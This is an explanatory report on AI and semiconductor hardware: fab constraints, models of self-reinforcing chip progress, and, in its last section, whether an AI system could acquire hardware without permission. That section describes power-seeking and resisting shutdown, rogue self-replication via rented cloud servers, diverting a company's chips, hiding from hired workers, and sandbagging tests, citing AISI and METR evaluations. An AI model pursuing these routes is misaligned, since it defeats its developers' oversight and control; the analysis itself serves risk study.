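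TSMC seems to have been optimistic when it told investors in July that it foresaw no bottlenecks to its expansion because it orders machines well in advance. By that month its expected need for equipment had reached 1.9 times its original estimate, Tom's Hardware reports, and some delivery times have since stretched to eight months. ASML also forecasts that it can't meet demand in 2027 or 2028.

### AI and robots inside fabs

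Chipmakers already use machine learning extensively. Working out the distorted mask patterns takes an enormous amount of computation, because the program has to simulate how light will form each part of the image. Machine learning can predict good shapes for much of the pattern, and GPUs speed up the rest. In this step, AI chips directly help make more AI chips, but wafers still take as long to process as before.

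Machine-learning programs also sort images of defects, monitor sensors for signs that a machine is going out of adjustment, and assign wafers to machines. The aim is usually to raise yield. In the example above, reducing defects by a fifth would raise the yield of a Jalapeño-sized die from 43% to 51%, giving 18% more perfect chips from the same wafers. For a company that can't get enough wafers, that's worth more than the 10% area saving OpenAI's models found in Jalapeño's matrix unit.

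Outsiders can't easily tell how much of such a gain comes from AI, because foundries keep their customers' product yields secret and engineers change many things at once while a new process matures. For example, TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) reports a yield of nearly 90% for a test memory on its coming A14 process, but attributes none of it to AI.

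Robots now do most of the carrying in leading fabs. Vehicles on overhead rails move sealed boxes of wafers between machines, and robotic arms load them, partly because people bring in dust. People still maintain and repair the machines, investigate unusual faults and approve changes to the process. These jobs are harder to automate because the problems vary and a mistake can ruin many wafers.

Construction depends much more on people. Crews build the shell and the clean room, lay pipes for gases and very pure water, and install machines that arrive in pieces. TSMC has sped up mostly by building in more places. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that the company is building and equipping around 20 fabs at once, up from four or five in the past. Each still takes two to three years to build.

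### Ordering chips, running a fab or building one

An AI system with access to fabrication might be able to place orders with a foundry, direct the work of an existing fab, or have a new one built. These differ greatly in what they require:

| | Placing an order | Running an existing fab | Building a new fab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Design, masks, wafers, memory and packaging | Wages, materials, power, repairs | Up to about $25 billion, judging by TSMC's plans for Arizona |
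| People | Design team, and someone who can sign and pay | Fab staff and suppliers' technicians | Construction crews and installers, then fab staff |
| Materials and machines | The foundry and memory makers supply them | Blank wafers, gases, chemicals, spare parts | The same, plus EUV machines at about €240 million each |
| Time | About six months to first chips, as with Jalapeño | Months per batch | Three to five years to full output |
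| What AI could shorten | Design, checks, second versions | Fault-finding, scheduling, improving yield | Planning and part of the ramp-up |

Ordering chips requires the least, because the customer does not have to operate any machines. The designer in *AI with Authority* got a place on a shared wafer as a private individual, but that provides only a handful of small chips. A large order for a 3-nanometre accelerator requires a place in TSMC's production plans, which the company draws up with its customers years ahead. According to the notes on Patel's interview, Nvidia secured over 70% of the 3-nanometre capacity through 2027 by committing earlier than Google and Amazon did. Chen reports that Amazon's chip-design unit has since received more capacity, as it sends more designs for manufacture.

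Better AI could improve a company's order, for example by producing a design that suits the available packaging or needs less HBM per unit of work. It could also forecast the company's needs well enough to reserve capacity early. Customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay extra, and Tom's Hardware reports that some costs could rise by as much as 25%. But if the capacity is already sold, the company has to wait, however good its design is.

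An AI that controlled an existing fab could decide which products it makes. Based on 2025 figures, switching all advanced logic production to the four large designers' AI chips would have given them about eight times as many logic dies. But without more HBM and packaging, they could have made at most about 11% more finished chips of the same type, because they already used over 90% of the supply of both. So an AI in charge of TSMC's wafer fabs would also need the cooperation of memory makers, most of which are separate companies in other countries.

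The fab would also need outside help to keep its machines running. ASML earned €3.29 billion in a single quarter from servicing and upgrading machines it had already sold. A fab that lost access to ASML's technicians and parts could continue for a while, but its output would fall as machines broke down. Even if every employee followed the AI's instructions, switching a working line to a different product would require new masks and then months to process the first wafers.

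A new fab has the longest delays. In July TSMC announced another $100 billion for Arizona, which Wei said would pay for "four or more" fabs, including packaging plants. Dividing the total by four gives the table's figure of up to $25 billion each. Wei told investors in April that a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two years to reach full output, with no shortcuts. Construction of TSMC's second Arizona fab was complete by April 2026, but TSMC was still installing machines in October and expected volume production only in the third quarter of 2027, according to Wallstreetcn's report on TSMC's October 2026 earnings call.

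Money doesn't buy the missing experience either. Elon Musk plans to make chips outside the established foundries through his Terafab project. By October TSMC was discussing whether it could use some of Terafab's capacity, but Wei insisted that TSMC would have to operate any shared factory. TSMC benefits from discouraging competitors, so its warnings call for some caution. Still, its own timetable is no faster than the one it gives for others, even with more experience than anyone and a budget of $60–64 billion for 2026.

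Developing a new process takes even longer. TSMC says it takes five to seven years to develop a technology such as A14, build the capacity and reach high volume. Much of that time goes into making test wafers, measuring them and changing the process. If each round takes three months, five years allows 20 rounds in sequence. An AI that learned twice as much from each round might need only ten. But even if it thought a hundred times faster, it would still have to wait three months for each round, unless it could replace some of the experiments with accurate simulations.

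### A small private fab

Someone who couldn't get production capacity at TSMC or buy EUV machines might consider building a small fab with older technology. Older processes need neither EUV light nor the newest materials, and chipmakers do retire older equipment. TSMC, for example, plans to close a 6-inch wafer fab and an 8-inch one and use the space to support its leading-edge business.

Chips made on older processes do much less computation. QiMeng's first processor used a 65-nanometre process, which is eight generations behind Jalapeño's 3-nanometre process by the usual names (65, 45, 28, 20, 16, 10, 7, 5 and 3 nanometres). Nobody has made the same accelerator on both processes, so any comparison depends on assumptions about each generation.

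Suppose each generation fits 1.7 times as many circuits into the same area and cuts the energy per operation by 30% at the same clock speed. The energy figure is the top of the range that TSMC gives for A14 over its 2-nanometre process. The density figure is based on older generations, which usually brought larger gains than A14's 20% or so. Over eight generations, density rises by a factor of 1.7⁸ ≈ 70, and energy per operation falls to 0.7⁸ ≈ 0.058, or about a seventeenth, of its starting value.

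On these assumptions, it would take about 70 old chips of the same size to match one Jalapeño in arithmetic, and together they would draw about 12 kilowatts instead of 700 watts. The number of chips depends heavily on the assumed density gain. It would be about 26 if density rose by a factor of 1.5 per generation, and 256 if it doubled.

A 300-millimetre wafer holds about 60 dies of this size, so one modern accelerator is equivalent to more than a wafer of old chips. A private fab that finished 1,000 wafers a month, with no faulty dies, would add the equivalent of about 860 Jalapeños per month. The fab would need almost 14 years to match the 143,000 chips of a 100-megawatt site, and running all its chips would then take 1.7 gigawatts.

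Seventy of the old chips, each with its own ordinary memory, could together read data fairly quickly, so they might not need HBM. But they would have to exchange results constantly when running a large model, and sending data between chips takes more time and energy than sending it across one chip.

An AI that designs chips could recover some of the loss, for instance by building circuits for only one model, as Taalas does. But the best improvement OpenAI reported for a single circuit in Jalapeño was 56%. The same improvement across an entire chip would make up for less than two of the eight generations.

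## Forethought's model of self-reinforcing hardware progress

The smaller multiplier, shorter project and better yield described so far were each one-time gains. For hardware to drive self-improvement, each gain would have to help produce the next. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has built a clear model to estimate how strong this feedback could be, though many of the numbers in it are guesses.

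### Three loops and three explosions

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) describes three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI improves the algorithms, data and training methods behind the next AI. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research and design work of companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, so each chip computes more. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the materials and build and run the fabs, so more chips are made.

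The chip technology loop includes designing chips like Jalapeño as well as developing new manufacturing processes and lithography machines. AI would have to do all the thinking involved. Improving circuits and layouts, as AI has done at Google, OpenAI and AMD, is a small part of that work.

Davidson and colleagues expect AI to take over software research first, because AI companies have plenty of data on how their own staff work and software research doesn't need a factory. Chip research would come later because much of the knowledge passes from master to apprentice at companies that don't build AI models, and testing an idea often requires making something physical. Production probably comes last because it needs capable robots, and robotics has progressed slowly.

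Forethought uses "intelligence explosion" to mean very fast AI progress driven by AI's own work on AI, and sets no exact threshold. It considers three versions likely, because AI will probably take over the software loop first, then chip research, then chip production. A software explosion needs only the first loop, an AI-technology explosion needs the first two, and a full-stack explosion needs all three. The software loop keeps running in all three versions, because new chips leave room for new software that suits them.

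Hardware therefore matters most if software research can't sustain an explosion alone. In a scenario that Davidson and colleagues call "bumpy", better software quickly raises effective compute about 1,000-fold, but then software gains stall and progress slows until chip research and production take over. In their "gradual" scenario, AI progress doesn't accelerate until robots are building fabs. An explosion that relies on hardware would also involve more countries. A software explosion would most likely happen in the United States, where most AI compute is. An AI-technology explosion would also depend on chipmaking countries such as Taiwan and the Netherlands, and a full-stack explosion might involve China and the Gulf states as well.

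### When progress speeds up

A feedback loop doesn't necessarily accelerate, because research gets harder as a technology advances. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe this with an equation from the economics of innovation. They apply it to software, but it also works for chips:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the level of the technology, such as computations per dollar, and dA/dt is the speed at which it improves. E is research effort. The exponent λ determines how much extra effort helps, and it is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate one another's work. The exponent β determines how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

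growth rate = E^λ ÷ A^β

If research effort doubles once, the top of the fraction grows by a factor of 2^λ. A can then double λ/β times before the growth rate falls back to where it started. This number is the returns to research effort:

r = λ ÷ β

If r is 5, one doubling of effort supports five doublings of the technology.

While people do the research, E depends on how many of them companies hire. If AI does it, E depends on A, because chips that compute twice as much per dollar let a company run twice as many AI researchers on the same budget. Putting A in place of E gives:

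growth rate = A^(λ−β)

When r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as the technology improves. For example, if λ is 1 and r is 4, each doubling takes 59% as long as the one before. If λ is 1 and r is 0.8, each doubling takes 19% longer, so progress slows even though AI is still improving its own hardware. When r is exactly 1, every doubling takes the same time.

*Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) gives human population as an example of accelerating growth. The population took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million but 40 years to double from 3.2 billion, because more people had more ideas for growing food. Population growth has since slowed, although food production has kept up. So a feedback loop can stop accelerating for reasons other than physical limits.

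### The estimates for chips

The estimate for chip technology starts from historical data in an earlier report by Davidson. They suggest that each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, a 32-fold gain. Asterisk's *Moore's law may be coming to an end* describes Moore's law as the observation that the number of transistors a given sum buys doubles about every two years. If computation per dollar doubled at that pace, five doublings would take about ten years, so total research input would have doubled once a decade.

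Davidson and colleagues then adjust the figure in three steps:

| Step | r | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| All research inputs | 5 | Historical data |
| Thought alone, assumed to be 60% of the inputs | 3 | Assumption |
| Better chips also allow more capable models | 6 | Rough estimate |
| Easy discoveries run out | 4 | Judgement |

The 60% accounts for AI supplying the thought that goes into research but not the laboratories. Davidson and colleagues then double r because extra compute can both run more AI researchers and train better ones. Finally, they reduce r because returns fall over time. They would lower it further in deference to some experts who think current chip technology is close to its limits, but they still expect it to be comfortably above 1.

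Only the first row comes from data, and those data cover decades when people did the research and spending grew slowly. Davidson and colleagues call their note rough and put the chance that the chip technology loop would accelerate by itself at about 65%. That is cautious for an estimate of 4, so they evidently have limited trust in the adjustments.

However, the conclusion would hold even if the 60% figure were much too high. If the other steps stay the same, r would fall to 1 only if thought made up just 15% of research input. Without the doubling for better models, that threshold would be 30%.

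The estimate for chip production, about 80%, is based on the argument that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and fabs, which gives an r of 1. If the robots also help improve robot technology, r rises above 1. Scarce materials could pull it below 1, though innovation has so far more than made up for scarcity. The argument seems right if robots can do every job in the supply chain. But if people still had to make one part of each EUV machine by hand, doubling the number of robots would not double the number of machines.

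When several loops run together, Davidson and colleagues add the loops' r values. AI's research capacity depends on software efficiency multiplied by computing power, so a gain in either helps research on both. If software had an r of 0.7 and chip technology 0.6, neither would accelerate alone, but their combined r would be 1.3, and together they would accelerate. Davidson and colleagues put the chance of acceleration at about 50% for software alone, 75% for software and chip technology together, and 90% for all three loops.

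The combined figures are lower than they would be if the loops were independent, because the same fact could weaken all three, for example if extra intelligence turned out to help research very little. If they were independent, the chance that at least one would accelerate would be 96.5%. All these figures also leave out regulation, conflict and other ways people might slow things down, so the overall chances are lower still.

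### Experiments and tasks that AI can't do

Counting thought as 60% of research input involves an assumption about how thought and experiments combine. Multiplying r by 0.6 is correct if the total behaves like this:

research input = thought^0.6 × experiments^0.4

A thousandfold increase in thought with no extra experiments would then count as a 63-fold increase in research input. But if every advance needs a fixed number of test wafers, extra thought produces no further advances once the wafers run out. It's impossible to tell from the historical data which is closer to the truth, because spending on researchers and on equipment grew together. Chan and colleagues also write in a note that estimates of r based on all research spending are higher than they would be for labour alone.

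AI can partly compensate by choosing experiments more carefully or simulating some of them, though this helps more with designing circuits than with developing new manufacturing processes.

Work that AI can't do at all sets a stricter limit. Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, finds that AI's effect on a field depends on its share of the research tasks, its productivity at them, and the strength of the bottlenecks. If people still had to do 10% of a project's work at their usual speed, the project could go at most ten times as fast, even if AI did the other 90% instantly.

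Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over the remaining tasks fast enough. In their model, progress in one research sector helps the others, and higher output pays for more research. In one simulation, AI does all software research and 5% of other research, and growth becomes infinite within six years, so even a little automation outside software can matter. But the result is theoretical, and Chan and colleagues point out that there are no data on which tasks will resist automation. Work on this is at an early stage, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), by Cunningham and colleagues, lists a model with separate software and hardware sectors as future work.

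The growth equation also assumes that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same factor, whether there are a thousand of them or a billion. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* calls this implausible, because researchers need separate tasks whose results fit together. If λ shrinks as the workforce grows, r could fall below 1 long before the technology reaches a physical limit. According to the essay, automating research would probably still produce a technological explosion, but the usual evidence for one is too weak.

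### How far hardware can improve

Even a strong feedback loop stops when there is nothing left to improve. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) estimates that chip technology can improve by about six orders of magnitude (factors of ten), chip production by about five and software by about twelve.

The estimate for chip technology is based on how many operations a chip can do per joule. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, in *Limits to the energy efficiency of CMOS microprocessors*, found that the kind of transistor circuits used in nearly all chips could become 50 to 1,000 times more efficient. Forethought assumes a 200-fold improvement, or about two orders of magnitude. At the pace of Moore's law, that would take about 15 years.

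Forethought bases its figure of six orders of magnitude on Landauer's limit, a law of physics that sets the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, one joule is enough for at most 3 × 10²⁰ erasures. If each operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, the maximum is 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Today's chips do about 10¹³, which leaves room for a three-millionfold improvement. The ten-bit figure is a rough estimate. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in principle go beyond the limit.

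The last four of these orders of magnitude need a replacement for today's technology. Transistors can't keep shrinking, and Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance* projects that the shrinking will stop by the time their key dimensions reach 0.7 nanometres. A replacement would need its own machines and factories. TSMC takes five to seven years to bring an ordinary new process to high-volume production, so an entirely new technology would probably take longer, at least at first.

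Forethought bases its limit on chip production on how much energy AI chips could use. In 2025 they used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity, and Forethought assumes this share could grow 100-fold. It also estimates that solar power on Earth could increase the world's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Combined, that is a 300,000-fold increase, which Forethought rounds down to five orders of magnitude. It adds nine more orders of magnitude if people could capture all the sun's energy in space. These are estimates of what physics allows, and covering much of the Earth with solar panels would face objections long before growth reached those limits.

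AI ability rises much more slowly than compute. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took about 1,000 times as much effective compute. Taking chips to Landauer's limit, a gain of six orders of magnitude, would therefore be worth about two such steps, and the 200-fold improvement available with current technology would be worth less than one.

### The time each cycle takes

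The growth equation treats progress as continuous, but better chips arrive in batches. With an r of 4, a λ of 1 and a first doubling that takes two years, the equation predicts that the fourth doubling will take five months and the seventh about one month. TSMC needed six months just to make the first Jalapeño chips. The equation therefore soon predicts improvements faster than anyone could manufacture the new chips.

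In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time for one trip around a feedback loop its generation time. He proves that growth can reach infinity at a particular date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero quickly enough. If every cycle takes at least six months, only a finite number of cycles fit into any period, and each adds a finite amount.

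He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. Suppose AI researchers run on chips and take two years to double the chips' speed. They then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the next half a year, and so on. The total time is:

2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

After four years, the chips would be infinitely fast. Now suppose manufacturing prevents any cycle from being shorter than six months. The doublings finish after 2, 3, 3.5 and 4 years, so after four years the chips are 16 times as fast. From then on, their speed doubles every six months, which is four times the pace of Moore's law but no longer accelerating.

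When the cycle length is fixed, growth is linear if each cycle adds the same amount and exponential if each adds the same percentage. If the percentage keeps rising, growth is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite. Ord thinks progress in an explosion would probably accelerate while AI shortened the cycles, continue at a steady exponential rate once they couldn't get any shorter, and then level off near some limit. He warns that even steady progress could be dangerous, because a tenfold speed-up would pack ten years of progress into each year.

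The cycles vary greatly in length. According to Ord, improving the software around a model can take seconds, improving its training takes months, and developing a successor to EUV lithography takes decades. Companies can start designing a new chip before the previous one comes back from the factory, as OpenAI has done. This gives them new chips more often but doesn't shorten the feedback loop, because a chip still in the factory can't help design its successor.

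Davidson and colleagues reply that the delays will shrink as AI improves. They suggest that factories might eventually double the stock of chips in days, because fruit flies, whose brains also compute, can double their numbers that quickly. A pair of flies can become about 200 adults in eight days. They admit that a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs and that flexible chips might take longer to make. The example shows that physics allows fast copying of something that computes, but not how to speed up a fab.

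### What a 14% gain every five months would mean

OpenAI's best result on AMD's GPU circuits was a 14% gain from less than five months' work. If somebody could repeat such a gain every five months, it would compound to:

1.14^(12/5) = 1.37

This is a 37% improvement per year. Moore's law, a doubling every two years, gives a factor of √2, or 41% per year. An AI that kept up its best result indefinitely would therefore fall slightly short of that pace. Asterisk reports that, depending on the measure, Moore's law has already stalled or will soon reach physical limits, so 37% could still exceed the current trend on some measures.

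The comparison overstates the AI's contribution, because a whole chip improves much less than its most improved circuits, and the 14% doesn't measure performance per dollar. If the whole chip improved by 4% each time, the yearly gain would be about 10%. Repeated work on the same circuits also yields smaller and smaller improvements.

Some of the improvement would have happened without AI. If the 14% is a normal year's progress, as OpenAI suggested, AI would only raise annual improvement from 14% to 37%, a factor of 1.37 ÷ 1.14 = 1.20. Gains from new manufacturing processes would come on top of this.

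A 14% gain every five months is ordinary exponential growth. For progress to accelerate, the gains would have to get larger or the rounds shorter. Rounds can be this short only because they don't have to run on chips from the previous round. OpenAI's model, for example, ran on existing chips and didn't have to wait for AMD's new ones. If each round did need the previous round's chips, it would take at least 11 months, five to design the circuits and six to manufacture the chips, and the yearly gain would fall from 37% to about 15%.

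### The case for watching software first

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should pay attention to software first. Their group includes neural network pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI. They write that AI is rapidly getting better at AI research, and that a company can use an improved system for that research almost immediately. Hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that take years.

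Forethought also estimates how quickly a software loop could accelerate. Historical data from three areas of AI research give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, although the plausible range includes values below 1 in two of them. With average values, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, nine doublings take about 17 months, after which progress is more than ten times as fast as it is now. A software loop could therefore become ten times as fast in slightly more time than the 15 months it took to design and manufacture Jalapeño.

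Ord's objection also applies to this calculation. The ninth doubling would take about two weeks, while training a leading model can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest that AI could improve an existing model repeatedly without retraining it from scratch, but they don't know how far this can go. Their estimate isn't fully independent of Forethought's, because Davidson is a co-author.

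The difference in cycle time is still large enough to support Forethought's main point. A chip technology loop with an r of 4 would be stronger than the software loop, but the software loop has shorter cycles, so it can get far ahead before the chip technology loop completes its first round.

### How a shortage of compute could slow software

The software loop also uses chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens per day, and that an AI uses about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a human researcher's work. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers once its models reach expert level, though the real number could be ten times higher or lower. With so many researchers, compute for testing their ideas would be the scarce resource.

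Suppose a company has enough compute for 100 large experiments per month, and 10 of them succeed. With ten times as many AI researchers, it could choose its experiments more carefully, and perhaps 20 would succeed, which would only double its progress.

More efficient software doesn't necessarily let a company run more experiments. If a useful experiment must be a hundredth the size of the main training run, an algorithm that doubles the value of every operation improves the experiments and the main run equally, so the company can still run only 100 experiments. New chips would allow more, unless the company used them all to make the main run bigger.

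Chan and colleagues say that, on the limited data available, a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether they have to. Researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments, and AI might find better ways to do this, but some methods show their value only at large scale. For example, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings fairly small gains unless compute is plentiful.

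Past growth in compute may also have inflated the estimates of r for software, because some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from having more chips. If software's r were 0.8 with a fixed supply of chips, the software loop alone would slow down. By Forethought's rule of adding r values, a chip technology loop with an r of just over 0.2 would make the two loops together accelerate, but each round of that acceleration would have to wait for new chips.

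## Whether an AI system could obtain hardware for itself

In every case so far, people decided to acquire the hardware. OpenAI's models helped design Jalapeño, but OpenAI's managers chose to build the chip and paid for it. An AI system might also seek hardware without anyone's permission. It would probably try to get existing chips, because new ones take months to arrive even when a foundry cooperates. How serious this danger is depends on whether a capable system would try and how far it would get.

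### Why a system might seek resources

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the best-known early case that an AI system would try to obtain hardware for itself. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves and acquire resources unless designers explicitly counteracted these "drives". The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the idea further in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He named it the instrumental convergence thesis because agents with very different final goals would converge on the same instrumental goals, which are pursued as means to an end.

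Applied to hardware, the argument has five premises:

1. The system chooses its actions by how well they serve some goal.
2. For most goals, more computing power and other resources make success more likely.
3. The system is capable enough to recognise this.
4. It can get the resources at a cost below their benefit.
5. Nothing else in its goals, such as respect for its owners' wishes, outweighs that benefit.

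If all five hold, the system will try to get more hardware, whether its goal is to cure a disease or to win at chess. Omohundro chose chess to show how harmless the goal could be. In *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, he predicts that a carelessly designed chess robot would resist being switched off, because it could then no longer play, and would break into other machines to copy itself. He also says a system would consider changing its own hardware, because a lasting gain in efficiency helps with everything it does afterwards.

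For the second premise, Bostrom points out that more computing power would let a system run faster or for longer, and that other resources could provide backups. Even a small goal might not limit the resources a system seeks. A system told to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32, as long as the extra checks had no downside for it.

In practice, getting more hardware would take effort and carry risk, and Bostrom accepts that a system with no easy way to acquire resources may do better not to try. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of completing its task on the computer it already has, and more servers would raise that to 92%. If trying to get them carries a 5% risk of being noticed and shut down, its chance of success falls to 0.95 × 0.92 = 87%. But if the task is so hard that the servers would raise the chance from 10% to 60%, the attempt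 is worth the risk, since 0.95 × 0.60 = 57%. The argument that an AI system would seek more hardware is therefore much stronger for very difficult or open-ended goals than for ordinary tasks.

### Objections to the argument

Mathematical work gives the second premise some support. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in many environments, the best strategy for a randomly chosen goal tends to lead to states with more power. For example, if one door leads to a single outcome and another leads to a room with three further doors, an agent that ranks the four outcomes at random will prefer the second door three times out of four. Hardware is like the second door because an agent can use it for many things.

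In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow also considers randomly selected desires and reaches a more sceptical conclusion. He finds that rational agents would lean towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping their present desires. But he argues that we shouldn't think such an agent is more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. Critics reply that his models contain no action comparable to acquiring resources, which helps an agent mainly by improving its position for later choices.

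Part of the disagreement is about what counts as more power. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds some truth in the thesis that they will, but doubts that it predicts much, because we can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. For example, whether a thousand GPUs give an agent more power than a government's trust depends on the agent's goals. He thinks the thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, but no current system has such a chance.

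I think the fifth premise is the weakest. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that showing power to be useful for many goals doesn't show that agents will pursue it. Most people could use their neighbour's savings to further their plans, but they don't steal them, because they care about other things too. To predict a catastrophe, one must also show that AI systems would care so little about the consequences that they would accept humanity's loss of power to achieve their goals. Similarly, on a smaller scale, showing that a system needs more chips doesn't show that it would take them without permission. It can ask for them, and if its developers trained it well, it will accept a refusal.

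The usual reply is that training may not produce a power-seeking system. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* warns that punishing visible power-seeking could teach a system to seek power discreetly, because power often leads to results that developers reward. It also cites an experiment in which language models fine-tuned to maximise their reward in games took the most power-seeking actions. So the tendency depends on how developers train a model, and researchers can study it through experiments as well as philosophical argument.

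The evidence so far is mixed. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which covers models released up to October 2025, found no evidence that any of them had spontaneously tried to copy itself. In July 2026, however, AISI discovered that some agents in one of its tests had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. Those agents were working on a task AISI had given them, so the episode is better evidence that agents can overstep their limits than that they will try to obtain hardware.

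### From one server to many

To run outside its developer's control, an AI system would need a copy of its own parameters, money, and a computer. It would have to install itself there and keep its access. If it then earned more than the computer cost, it could rent a second one and repeat the process, which researchers call rogue replication.

The parameters of the best models are hard to get because their developers guard them, but some companies publish the parameters of their models. AISI cites outside estimates that these open models trail the leading closed ones by four to eight months. A system based on an open model could skip this first step and would be only slightly less capable.

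Whether the number of copies grows depends on a simple ratio. If the system spends everything it earns on next month's computers, the number it can run changes each month by this factor:

growth factor = monthly income per server ÷ monthly cost per server

Suppose a server with eight accelerators is just large enough for the model and costs $3 per chip per hour, or $17,280 for a 30-day month. If the copies running on it earn $24,000 a month, the factor is 1.39, and one server becomes about 50 after a year. If they earn $16,000, the factor is 0.93, and the system can't keep its first server. As with the returns to chip research, growth can sustain itself only if the factor is above 1.

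Honest work would probably not keep the factor above 1 for long. Anyone can run the same open model legally, without hiding, and sell the same services. This competition pushes prices down towards the cost of computing, which leaves little profit to reinvest. A rogue system would have to earn more than its legal competitors or pay less for its computers. It could do either through crime, but that would attract the attention of victims, banks and the police. Growth would also slow once the copies had taken the most profitable jobs.

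Fifty servers would still be a small operation by the standards of AI companies. The imaginary training run at the start of this report used 100,000 chips for 90 days. On the 400 chips in these servers, the same run would take about 62 years. Renting all 100,000 chips for 90 days at $3 an hour each would cost about $650 million. So such a system could run many copies of itself and perhaps fine-tune them, but it couldn't train a much better successor from scratch. Rogue replication would contribute little to self-improvement until the system controlled far more hardware or found much more efficient training methods.

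An agent already working inside an AI company would have a shorter route. The company has both the parameters and the chips, and the agent may have permission to start jobs on the chips. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, studied the risk of such "rogue deployments" in a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers agents that these companies use internally. A system that diverted 1% of a 100,000-chip cluster would have 1,000 chips, more than twice as many as in the example above, without needing any money. But the company's engineers could find the job and stop it, whereas copies spread across several cloud providers would be harder to trace.

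### Tests of the necessary abilities

AISI has tested how well models carry out the steps of self-replication. Its benchmark, RepliBench, has 20 evaluations, and AISI used 11 of them to track progress over time. Those 11 cover four stages: obtaining the model's parameters, obtaining compute, copying the model onto it, and staying there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. AISI normally gives a model ten attempts at each task.

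The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two leading models were succeeding more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of the early tasks, obtaining money and compute, and had more trouble copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

AISI cautions that the tasks are simpler than the real actions and judges that the models would be unlikely to succeed under real conditions. A real attempt would involve several successive steps, and the system would have to remain undetected throughout. If a system had a 60% chance of success at each of four stages and a single failure exposed it, it would complete all four only 13% of the time (0.6⁴). It would do better if failures went unnoticed and it could try again. The 60% is an average over tasks of very different difficulty, so the calculation only shows how quickly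 the odds fall as stages are added.

These results are more than a year old, and models have improved a great deal since, so current ones would probably score higher. AISI also notes that it may generally underestimate what models can do. One possible reason is sandbagging, or deliberately performing badly on a test. AISI showed that models can sandbag when told to, but a search of more than 2,700 transcripts of past tests found no model openly reasoning about doing so unprompted.

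Developers are giving AI agents more ways to handle money. AISI examined over 1,000 public interfaces that connect AI systems to financial tools. Among those published between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share let an agent carry out transactions as well as read data. These tools have legitimate uses, but they remove one practical obstacle to a system paying for its own computers.

### Renting, buying or commissioning chips

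A system with money could rent accelerators, buy existing ones, or order a custom chip. The table is based on an accelerator that rents for $3 an hour and sells for $30,000. Actual prices vary with the model and order size, but the differences between the three options are so large that this variation hardly matters.

| | Renting cloud time | Buying accelerators | Commissioning an ASIC |
|---|---|---|---|
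| Smallest useful purchase | One eight-chip server for an hour: $24 | One eight-chip server: $240,000 for the chips | A complete design: about $600 million, plus production |
| Delay | Minutes, if chips are free | Delivery and installation | 15 months from first RTL code to first chips, as with Jalapeño |
| People who must take part | Possibly none | Seller, carrier, installers, site owner | Design firm, foundry, memory makers, packagers, server builders, data-centre staff |
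| Who could notice | Cloud provider, payment company | All of these, and the power supplier | Practically everyone in the supply chain |

Renting servers is the only option that an AI system could complete entirely through a computer. It is also the easiest to reverse, because the provider can switch off a server as soon as it becomes suspicious.

At these prices, buying an accelerator becomes cheaper than renting one only after 10,000 hours of use, or nearly 14 months, not counting electricity and the rest of the server. If a rogue system owned its hardware, no cloud provider could cut it off, but somebody would have to receive the hardware, plug it in and repair it. Eight chips rated at 1,200 watts each, like Nvidia's GB200, need almost 10 kilowatts before cooling, and a large collection of them needs a data centre. The system could hire people for these jobs without telling them who their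 employer was, though each hire would add someone who might ask questions.

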